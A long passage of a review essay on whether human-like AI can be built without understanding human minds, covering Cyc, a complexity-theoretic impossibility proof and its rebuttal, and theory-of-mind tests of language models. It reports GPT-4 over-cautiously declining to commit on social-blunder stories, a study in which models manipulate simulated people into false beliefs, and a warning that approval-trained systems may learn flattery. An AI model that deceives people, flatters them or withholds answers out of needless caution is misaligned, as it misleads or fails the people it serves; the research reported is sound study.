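The comparison with a child is inexact because, by a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while a language model trains on trillions. Children must therefore start with some innate knowledge or abilities, or learn a great deal from things other than words, or both. Mitchell, who approves of Turing's proposal, thinks infants may have innate core knowledge of space, time, causes and other agents. To build a machine that learns as efficiently as a child, developers might have to find out what that knowledge is.

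Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers have repeatedly erred by trying to build their own understanding of a task into machines. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He recommends building in only general methods of search and learning, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

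These cases are strong evidence against the idea that builders must understand how people do a task. But each had a clear measure of success. A program wins or loses a game of Go, and a speech recogniser gets a word right or wrong. Comforting a grieving woman has no such measure. If developers use her approval as the measure, the system may learn to please her even when she needs to hear something unwelcome. Understanding what makes comfort good would help developers choose a better target.

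Evolution produced minds without a theory of how they work. Turing compared the design of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected an experimenter to work faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

But evolution took an enormous amount of time. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience" of the world, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin veneer on top. Evolution therefore shows that a mind can arise without anyone being able to explain it, but not that people can build one this way in a reasonable time.

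Dog breeding took much less time. People bred dogs that herd sheep and respond to a shepherd's whistle long before anyone knew about genes. They succeeded partly because they started with wolves, which already had minds. Developers of language models start with an enormous amount of human writing, which is a product of minds, so they don't have to repeat all of evolution's work either. It is unclear how much of Moravec's older layer that writing contains.

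### Cyc and the language models

Researchers have seriously tried both approaches on common sense. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which Denning cites, tried to write it down. Its rules included "you can't be in two places at the same time", and that people drinking a cup of coffee hold the open end up. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that 100 person-years of work since 1984 had produced about a million handwritten axioms. By the time he died in 2023, his team had spent more than 2,000 person-years and written more than 25 million rules, according to PlanetKR's obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*. That comes to about fifty rules per person per working day. Turing's estimate implies that writing a mind by hand would take 3,000 person-years, and 2,000 is two-thirds of that.

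Lenat expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would start learning by reading. Yuxi Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the project's cost at $200 million and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

Language models first learn from text. Few authors write that a coffee cup should be held open end up, but many describe people knocking over mugs and mopping the floor. Suppose training adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts "spilled" after "he turned the full cup upside down". The model has then learned part of what Lenat's rule expresses, and perhaps also that the rule matters less when the cup is empty, without anyone having to notice the rule first.

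Writers reveal things they couldn't state as rules. A novelist may be unable to explain how to talk to a widow, but she can write a scene in which a neighbour gets it wrong. Thousands of such scenes contain evidence about what hurts and what helps. Denning is right that Cyc's failure shows how much knowledge is hard to state deliberately, but people still put a good deal of it into what they write.

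In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat doubted that learning systems without hand-coded knowledge could hold prolonged conversations that lead to decisions involving human life. People now have long conversations about their illnesses and marriages with systems built without a database of common sense. Some of the advice they get is bad, but the systems can hold these conversations without the hand-coded knowledge Lenat thought they would need.

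Cyc still has the advantage that an engineer can find and correct the rule behind a wrong conclusion. Nobody can list everything a language model has learned about cups, or be sure that it didn't learn a shortcut that works in most texts but fails in a real kitchen. Text also seems to be a poor source of some kinds of tacit knowledge. A model could be trained on everything written about cycling and be no closer to keeping a bicycle upright, so a robot would need practice.

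### How much explanation builders need

Engineers have often succeeded with partial explanations. Rapaport mentions steam engines, which people built without being able to analyse them fully. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines.

Aeroplanes, another popular example, don't show that builders can do without theory, because the Wright brothers had a formula relating lift to wing area and speed. In 1901 they tested about two hundred small wings in a wind tunnel and found that a standard figure used in the formula was wrong. They lacked a full explanation of how a wing produces lift, which physicists were only then working out, but they could measure lift and so tell whether one wing was better than another.

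In a passage that Mitchell quotes, the computer scientist Terry Winograd compared AI in 1977 to medieval alchemy, in which people mixed substances to see what happened and collected the data from which chemistry later grew. Some alchemists made useful things without a theory to guide them. The ruler of Saxony locked up Johann Böttger to make gold, and Böttger helped to produce Europe's first hard porcelain in 1708. He never made gold, because no chemical process can turn another element into it. Without a theory of elements, he had no way of knowing that he could make porcelain but not gold.

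The second premise of the building reading is therefore false as a general rule. People can build things they can't explain if they have enough examples to learn from or a good way to measure progress. The premise is more plausible when they have neither. Developers have plenty of examples of what people say to the bereaved, and can measure how well a model predicts what a person will do, but they have no examples of machines known to feel sorrow and no way to detect sorrow in one. They might build such a machine by accident, but they couldn't work towards it deliberately or know that they had succeeded.

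A machine may also be skilled without having a mind. A functionalist would say that a machine with the right internal organisation really understands, just as an aeroplane really flies without flapping its wings. Someone who thinks understanding requires felt experience would not count even perfect conversation as understanding. The replies from learning and evolution remove the main reason for thinking that ignorance alone keeps human-level performance out of reach, but they don't settle this dispute.

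### Recognising empathy without an account of it

The second premise of the recognising reading is also too strong. According to this premise, nobody is justified in saying that a machine has a capacity without knowing what the capacity consists of. But goldsmiths had reliable tests for telling gold from brass long before anyone knew about atoms. People could also recognise one another's grief before there was a science of psychology.

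However, a test has to be reliable for the kind of thing being tested. Tears and halting words are good evidence of grief in people because people who show them are usually grieving. Halting words are much weaker evidence of grief in a language model, which learned them from people's writing. In this narrower form, the recognising reading is a reasonable objection to anyone who concludes that a chatbot cares because it sounds caring.

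Our limited knowledge of how humans think counts equally against confident claims that AI can't have empathy. If nobody knows what empathy is, nobody knows that AI lacks it, although people sometimes use the same premise to argue that AI can't have it. Anyone who confidently denies that AI has empathy must identify something empathy requires and show that the machine doesn't have it. Stewart proposes a nervous system, and Misselhorn proposes the feeling itself. Either might be correct, but anyone who relies on one is claiming to know part of what empathy consists of, and so can't also argue that nobody knows what it is.

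Our ignorance of the human mind doesn't make it equally likely that AI systems have empathy and that they lack it. We have no full account of empathy, but we can be very confident that a thermostat has none, because nothing about it suggests otherwise. The most obvious reason to think language models feel sympathy is what they say, but training on human text can explain their words without any feeling. This weakens the case for machine feeling, but it isn't direct evidence against it, since a system that did feel something might have learned its words in the same way. Someone who thinks today's models probably feel nothing can therefore defend that view with evidence about how they work, but not with our ignorance of the human mind.

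### Predicting a system nobody can explain

Even if builders don't need an explanation, the people who use a system may suffer from the lack of one. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate what load it will bear before anyone drives over it. Developers of a language model have much less to calculate from, so they rely heavily on testing it on many cases and counting the failures.

Turing showed early on how little we may learn about a program by watching what it does. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. It used only 1,000 units of storage, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Most systems are less erratic, and developers can look inside a model. But even a long record of good answers may not be enough to predict how a system will answer a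 new question.

Kambhampati's main concern in 2021 was this kind of risk. He accepted that learning works for tacit knowledge, but complained that researchers were also using it where people had explicit knowledge. A system that learns its own representations from raw data may reason in ways that people can't interpret or contest. He cited a commercially approved system for detecting skin cancer that was easily misled by surgeons' ink marks next to harmless moles, a mistake nobody would have thought to warn a human doctor about.

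We can't fully explain a nurse's judgement either, but we know from long experience how nurses go wrong. They get tired, or they become too fond of one patient. Machines may fail in ways that nobody thinks to check for. Denning goes further and argues that if machines can't infer the context we leave unspoken, they may be impossible to align reliably with our intentions. His conclusion is too strong, because current systems do infer some of that context, but his worry is reasonable wherever a mistake would be serious and hard to notice.

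Rapaport's comments on self-driving cars suggest a fairer standard than perfection, which is whether the cars reduce the total number of serious accidents. They may have fewer of the accidents that human drivers have but introduce some new kinds. The same standard could apply to a system that talks to bereaved people, but showing that dangerous mistakes are rare takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the system makes one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, its developers would need about 30,000 test conversations without any. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about training data implies that even then, the result would hold only if later conversations resembled those in the test.

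## A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data, and the objection to it

Training can get around our ignorance of the human mind only if it can find a program that behaves as people do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that it can't do this in any realistic amount of time. They assume for the sake of the proof that the mind is a kind of computation, so they accept that such a program exists, and their theorem is about how hard it is to find.

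They dispute some AI companies' claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it.

### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. If a method takes n^3 steps for an input of n symbols, 100 symbols take a million steps, which a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. If a method takes 2^n steps, every extra symbol doubles the work, and the same computer needs about 40 trillion years for 100 symbols. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^3, and intractable otherwise.

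Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as filling in a very large sudoku. Their theorem depends on the assumption that no such method exists, usually written P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

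A method counts as solving a problem only if it works for every possible input. An intractable problem can therefore have many easy cases, which is important when assessing the claimed proof.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has examples of human behaviour and wants a program that behaves similarly. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person showed in it. The situation might be a message from a friend whose father has died, together with everything she said before, and the behaviour a reply. Both s and b are written as strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of s.

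The examples come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up. Ingenia can keep drawing examples, and they contain no errors or sampling bias. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The finished program must be no longer than some limit K, because it has to fit in the available memory. It succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

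Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might display in that situation. The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the same probability for a program that picks behaviours at random. If people might display 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, that fraction is 1%.

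The program has to beat guessing by a "non-negligible" margin ε(n), meaning one that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n as n grows. For situations of length 100, where guessing scores 1%, a margin of 1/n would require a score of 2%, and a margin of 1/n^2 would require only 1.01%. The method only has to produce such a program with some non-negligible probability δ(n), which could be one attempt in a hundred.

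A program could therefore pass even if 98 out of every 100 of its replies to the bereaved were ones no person would give. According to the theorem, no tractable method can reliably meet even this standard. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers have worse data than Ingenia and aim higher, so their task must be at least as hard.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara's work in 2022 showed to be intractable. Someone supplies random examples of strings of n bits, each with a yes-or-no answer, and promises that one of two things is true:

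1. Some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right answer.
2. No program of length at most k, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which is true. The extra term in the second case is tiny. If c is one half, it is about 0.1 percentage points for strings of 100 bits and less than 1 in 10^30 for strings of 10,000 bits.

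It can be hard to tell whether a perfect program exists or no useful program does, because someone who has studied thousands of examples without spotting a rule can't tell whether there isn't one or they have missed it. They could try every program up to k bits long, but there are about 2^(k+1) of those.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, as follows:

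1. Treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours. There are two behaviours, one of which is right each time, so guessing scores 50%. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

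If a perfect program exists, each run of the learning method has a fair chance of finding a program that beats guessing. If that chance is 1 in 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program of the allowed length does noticeably better than guessing, even the best score will be close to 50%. Testing each program on a million fresh examples would be enough to tell 51% from 50%. The procedure is fast if the learning method is fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, the fast learning method can't exist.

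Van Rooij and colleagues extend this result to open-ended abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers couldn't get around it by building the parts of a mind separately. If they could build and combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Ingenia's task, but in the proof the examples come from Perfect-vs-Chance and need not have anything to do with people. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on these examples. It could not then be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

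The proof does work if Ingenia's method has to learn from any distribution that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy quotes the paper's appendix as requiring a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary rules from examples. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have long known that some rules are easy to follow but infeasible to learn, citing Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

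To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to other tasks. Its mathematics doesn't refer to people, so "human-like behaviour" could be replaced with "the right label for a photograph in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. The proof would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network to do it in 2012. In case someone insists that the problem is intractable despite their success, Guerzhoy adds the much easier task of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A computer only has to average the pixel values, but the proof would imply that learning this is intractable too.

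He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, or SAT, an NP-hard problem. Suppose someone planning a dinner has a long list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or we eat outside", and wants to know whether any arrangement meets them all. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every such list. But if each condition has only two parts, the problem is easy. "Ann comes or Ben stays away" means that if Ben comes, Ann must come too, so the planner can follow the chain of consequences and see whether it leads to a contradiction. It would be wrong to call a particular list of two-part conditions intractable because SAT is intractable in general. Likewise, human behaviour may be an easy case of a hard learning problem.

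Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people seldom send each other random strings of letters. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes very little, because a fast program could also generate behaviours with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output.

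The theorem's low standard for success is another reason to doubt that it applies to people. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable in each situation, so guessing scores 1%, and that "I don't know what to say" is one of the ten in a fifth of situations. A program that always gives this reply scores 20% without any training. This would not work in the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, where a program that always answers "yes" is right only about half the time.

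Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that existing AI systems fail to meet the theorem's standard. They attribute the systems' apparent success to a lack of critical testing, and they cite studies in which stricter tests found differences from humans. Such studies can refute a claim that a system behaves just like a person. But a system that behaved unlike people in a third of situations would still do far better than guessing, so many errors aren't evidence that it fails the theorem's standard.

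Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that real engineers must face a harder task than Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works on arbitrary distributions. Nobody has shown that learning from human data is that hard.

### A learner's built-in biases

Any set of examples fits many rules, so a learner needs a tendency to prefer some rules over others, which computer scientists call an inductive bias. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learner is better than the others on an arbitrary problem, but a learner with a suitable bias can do much better on a particular kind of problem. Krizhevsky's network, for example, searched for the same small patterns all over an image. This suits photographs, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

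*The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, describes a short rule that gradient-based methods, which train a network by many small adjustments, cannot learn in polynomial time. Suppose someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of 100 bits, and the answer is "yes" if the number of ones in those positions is odd. A guess that gets just one position wrong agrees with the right answers only half the time, so a learner gets almost no credit for being nearly right. But a program that assumes the rule has this form can treat each example as an equation and usually needs only slightly more than 100 examples to work out the secret positions.

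Something similar may be true of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program could produce it, and a learner with that program built in would need no data. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but learners with some of the right structure, or bias, built in might also do well. A proof that human behaviour cannot be learned from data would have to show that no bias available to engineers is good enough. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find suitable biases, but says nobody has proved that we never will.

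### Attempts to repair the proof

Repairing the proof would first require a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The next step might be to show that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues provide a starting point when they say that people can in principle compute anything computable with pen and paper. If people can carry out any algorithm, some examples of their behaviour might be as hard to learn from as the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance.

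Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. People can't keep many steps in their heads, so they write them down, and a learner that sees the written steps may find the task much easier. Leaving the steps out can make the task unnatural. For example, someone might encrypt messages with a one-time pad, which is a secret random key as long as the message. Neither a learner nor another person could predict the encrypted messages without seeing the key. Also, people may mostly carry out known algorithms, and the training data may include code for them.

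Van Rooij presented a more cautious version of the theorem in a talk. As Neerlandistiek (2024) reported it, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This leaves open whether engineers could succeed by making the right assumptions, as they do when they choose a type of network that suits photographs. The cautious version also doesn't answer Guerzhoy's main objection, which is about the data.

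Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also questions whether sceptics should take P ≠ NP for granted. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. He argues that if producing such beings is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. We don't have to choose between these options, because evolution had to succeed in only one case, and even an NP-hard problem can have easy cases. Evolution also didn't start from examples of human behaviour, so its success is little evidence of how long learning from such examples would take.

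### "Decoys" in 2026

The journal that published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published Guerzhoy's objection in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest (2026) restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without answering him in the main text. They say that training AI systems to human-level cognition is intractable, and that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI this way. They call any system people can build sooner a "decoy", which may seem to have a human mind but doesn't, and say that careful tests can expose it.

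Their comparison with the sun would go too far even if the proof were sound. An NP-hardness result describes how the work grows as situations become more complex. It doesn't specify how many years the work would take for situations as complex as the ones people deal with.

Van Rooij and Guest's practical advice is for psychologists, some of whom use AI systems in place of human participants or treat them as theories of the mind. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* describes this as a very risky choice based on misconceptions. Much of the advice doesn't depend on the theorem, since a system can predict what people do without explaining it. But van Rooij and Guest do need the theorem to call every system that anyone might build soon a "decoy" in advance. Without it, researchers have to test each system to find out how closely it resembles people.

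### What a sound proof would establish

If someone proved the theorem for human behaviour itself, developers could no longer expect to reach human-like behaviour just by adding data and computing power. The proof would presumably not cover learners with too much knowledge of human thinking built in, because such a learner could already contain the right program. Developers might then need an account of how humans think, as the building reading of the missing-account argument claims.

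Even so, the proof might not rule out human-level AI in the usual sense. Van Rooij and colleagues discuss "human-like" and "human-level" cognition together, but their formal condition concerns only whether a program does what people might do. A chess program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose, and engineers can train it by rewarding wins.

As it stands, the theorem shows that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can learn every rule that a short, efficient program could follow. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

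## Tests of whether language models can work out what people think

No one has proved whether language models can work out what people think, so researchers have to test them. Most of the tests are versions of tasks that psychologists designed for children, especially the false-belief task.

### The first results and the transparent bag

The psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested in 2023 that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. For the version of his paper published in 2024, research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't pass by remembering the answers. Each task included control stories in which the character knew the truth, and a model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly for every story. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many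 as six-year-olds do.

Tomer Ullman, also a psychologist, responded to the early results within weeks by testing GPT-3.5 on slightly changed stories. In one standard task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer. In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent and Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read, when a friend she trusted had told her what was inside, and when she had filled the bag herself.

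False-belief stories tend to resemble one another, and in most of them a character believes something false. A model that had learned only this pattern would pass the original task and fail Ullman's versions. He concluded that GPT-3.5 probably did not have theory of mind.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a reply from Pi and colleagues (2025), who examined models' errors on Ullman's stories. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it. Pi and colleagues therefore attributed the errors to poor knowledge of the physical world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. This is only a partial defence, because much of working out what people believe is noticing what they can see.

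In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave the same set of tests to language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and hints. It did worse on stories about social blunders, such as one in which a guest calls the curtains horrible, unaware that her host has just bought them. GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't contain enough information to tell whether the guest knew. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it answered correctly, so its problem was excessive caution. Llama 2 did better than people on these stories, but further tests suggested that it answered that the speaker didn't know almost regardless of the story.

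### What a good score can hide

A model's training data may include the tests it is given, since the Sally–Anne story, for example, appears in textbooks, lectures and thousands of papers. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on a large new set of theory-of-mind questions that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote.

A model can use shortcuts even when the stories are new. Natalie Shapira and colleagues named a 2024 critique of these tests after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. But Hans was watching his questioners, who relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. A language model might likewise rely on the wording of a question or choose the place the story mentions first.

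A model may also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that information when predicting or judging their actions. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with SimpleToM, a collection of very short stories. In one, Mary picks up a tube of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released that year, was right 95.6% of the time about what characters like Mary were aware of, but only 49.5% of the time about what they would do next, such as pay or complain. It was right only 15.3% of the time about whether their actions were reasonable, apparently because it judged them by facts they couldn't have known. With reminders and instructions to consider what the character knew, it got 93.5% of the predictions right.

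Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in a position paper later that year that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken", because most test only whether a model can predict another agent. In rock-paper-scissors, a model may correctly predict that an opponent who has always played rock will do so again, yet still not play paper. They call the ability to respond sensibly "functional theory of mind". The term refers to behaviour, not to the functional account of understanding.

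Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued in 2025 that researchers disagree about these tests partly because some ask whether a model behaves as people do, while others ask whether it produces the behaviour by similar computations. A test can also require abilities that have little to do with theory of mind, such as keeping track of a long story, so a model may fail it even if it can reason about beliefs.

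### Reasoning models on altered stories

Since that dispute, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested the reasoning models GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude on the classic tests and on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. They ran Claude both with and without its reasoning. They gave full marks for a correct answer with a correct explanation, and half marks when a model was nearly right or corrected itself when asked to explain.

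The classic tests are now too easy. Every model got full marks on the Sally–Anne stories, and all but Grok-3-mini did on the harder version, which is about what one character believes another believes. GPT-5 also got full marks on stories about white lies, sarcasm and double bluffs. Claude with reasoning and Grok-3-mini misinterpreted one in which a boy cleaning the kitchen covers it in flour, and his father walks in and says how clean everything is. Both models' reasoning included sarcasm as a possibility, but they answered that the father hadn't seen the flour yet.

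In the new version of the transparent bag, Jake finds a see-through shoebox that contains toys but has "nike shoes" on the label. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude with reasoning all got full marks. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label even in a story where he puts the toys in the box and writes the misleading label himself. When de Haan and colleagues asked why, it changed its answer and wrote that Jake had just put the toys there.

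De Haan and colleagues infer that Claude could already solve such problems and that reasoning helps it do so more reliably. Two of the altered stories were difficult for every model. On the other five, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning and 7 without. The test had few questions, and the researchers did not give them to people.

The lack of human results matters most for the two difficult stories. In one, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium. According to de Haan and colleagues, Adu will see the flower as soon as he comes back, so he will look for it where it now is. No model got either story fully right, although GPT-5 got half marks on the bag story. Claude labelled the chest story a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would go to the chest.

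De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the room. But the stories also say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question doesn't make clear whether he has looked around yet. A person might reasonably name the place where Adu expects the flower to be as he opens the door. Until someone gives these stories to people, the models' failure is hard to interpret.

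Claude's answer about the chest fits a pattern in older reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues include results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues obtained in 2025 on reworded Sally–Anne stories. In some of these stories, the character sees the object move. GPT-4o got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% and 36%. Its o3-mini, set to reason for as long as possible, got 99.5% and 28.5%. A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would score 100% and 0%. Some of the apparent progress on false beliefs may therefore have come from treating characters as mistaken whether or not they were, which is what Ullman had complained about.

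### How the ability develops during training

This tendency may come partly from the way people write about beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) studies it in two families of small open models, Olmo 2 and Pythia. Their developers have published copies saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when an ability appears.

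In one of the 192 passages that Rivière and colleagues used, David leaves some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The passage ends either with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. Someone keeping track of what David believes would choose "garage" both times.

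At the end of the main stage of training, the Olmo 2 model with 13 billion parameters did better than chance on false beliefs when the sentence contained "thinks" and worse than chance with the other ending. Late in training, its accuracy dropped suddenly on passages with "thinks" in which David had watched Marta move the wine and so knew where it was.

Rivière and colleagues then changed the last sentence to be about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so can't be wrong about where it is. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model still favoured "garage". The mistake is understandable, because people often write "thinks" when someone may be wrong and "knows" otherwise, which makes the word a useful clue in ordinary prose. A model that relies on this clue will do well on standard false-belief tasks without tracking who saw what.

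Some of the results are more encouraging. The model learned to report where the wine was at the start and at the end before it learned to predict where David would look, and it remained better at reporting the wine's location. We would expect this order if its grasp of beliefs were built on its grasp of events. However, it couldn't reliably say who had originally put the wine in the garage, and tended to name Marta. This is strange for a model that can apparently tell what David believes, since his beliefs differ from Marta's only because of what each of them did and saw. Further training as an assistant made the model better at questions about false beliefs that didn't use the word "thinks", but the word still affected its answers.

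The ability to work out what people think required both a large enough model and enough training text. The Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo 2 models, and stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest Olmo 2 model was trained on plenty of text but didn't improve much either. Only the larger Olmo 2 models improved substantially, after training on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

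These results count against the argument that we can't build an AI that understands minds without knowing how humans think, though only for a narrow ability. Nobody programmed Olmo 2 with the rule that people look for things where they left them, but it became sensitive to beliefs anyway. Much larger models such as GPT-5 may not share its failures, and their developers don't publish copies from different stages of training.

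### Making someone believe something

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models act within a story instead of only answering questions about it. The models had to give characters particular beliefs. For example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, while it is in reception. The model has to deceive Olivia, taking the role that Anne plays with Sally. It can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

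The model could move objects, put them in containers, change their settings, and send people in and out of rooms, but it could not tell Olivia anything directly. Some tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, and some combined two or three goals that all had to hold at the end. Slater and colleagues set 600 tasks, 440 of which involved false beliefs. They also turned each task into ordinary questions about a story in which somebody had already brought about the required beliefs. Forty people each did 15 of the active tasks.

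| | Questions about false beliefs answered | False beliefs created |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5 at saying what people believed, but less than half as well at making people believe something. Ranking the models only by their answers to questions would therefore have put Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5. The concern of Riemer and colleagues was justified for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two larger Claude models, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both tasks. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have helped, but their experiment can't show this.

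GPT-5 beat people by about 25 percentage points, although the comparison favoured people in some ways. The human participants worked with a picture of the rooms and could drag characters and objects around, because volunteers in a trial run had done badly with text. Slater and colleagues also excluded anyone who couldn't manage two easy practice tasks. On the other hand, the participants were paid £9 an hour to do repetitive puzzles, had only one attempt at each and had no particular reason to care what happened in them.

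The tasks came in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, and Slater and colleagues conclude that the setting affects models more than people. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-5. Its success rate on false-belief tasks typically varied by about four percentage points between settings, compared with about two for people. With only 88 such tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce about this much variation in GPT-5's results.

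Slater and colleagues made the simulated people much simpler than real ones. The simulated people go wherever they are sent, never guess and believe only what they have seen. Success requires keeping careful track of who was in which room. This is part of understanding other people, but it is a part we would expect computers to be good at. Slater and colleagues also point out that the results don't cover wishes, intentions or feelings.

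### Choosing the same word as a stranger

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a game in which the hard part is remembering what the other player doesn't know. It relies on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating, because each person expects the other to expect that choice. For example, if two friends lose each other in a city and can't phone, they may both go to the main station.

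Suppose one copy of a model plays a tailor and another copy plays a surgeon. Each sees the words *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*, and they win if they choose the same one. Rocca and colleagues ran the game under three conditions:

- Both players know who the other is. They should choose "stitches", which suits them both.
- The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor. They should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric and the tailor can work this out.
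- Neither knows who the other is. They should choose "bicycle", the one word that has nothing to do with either job.

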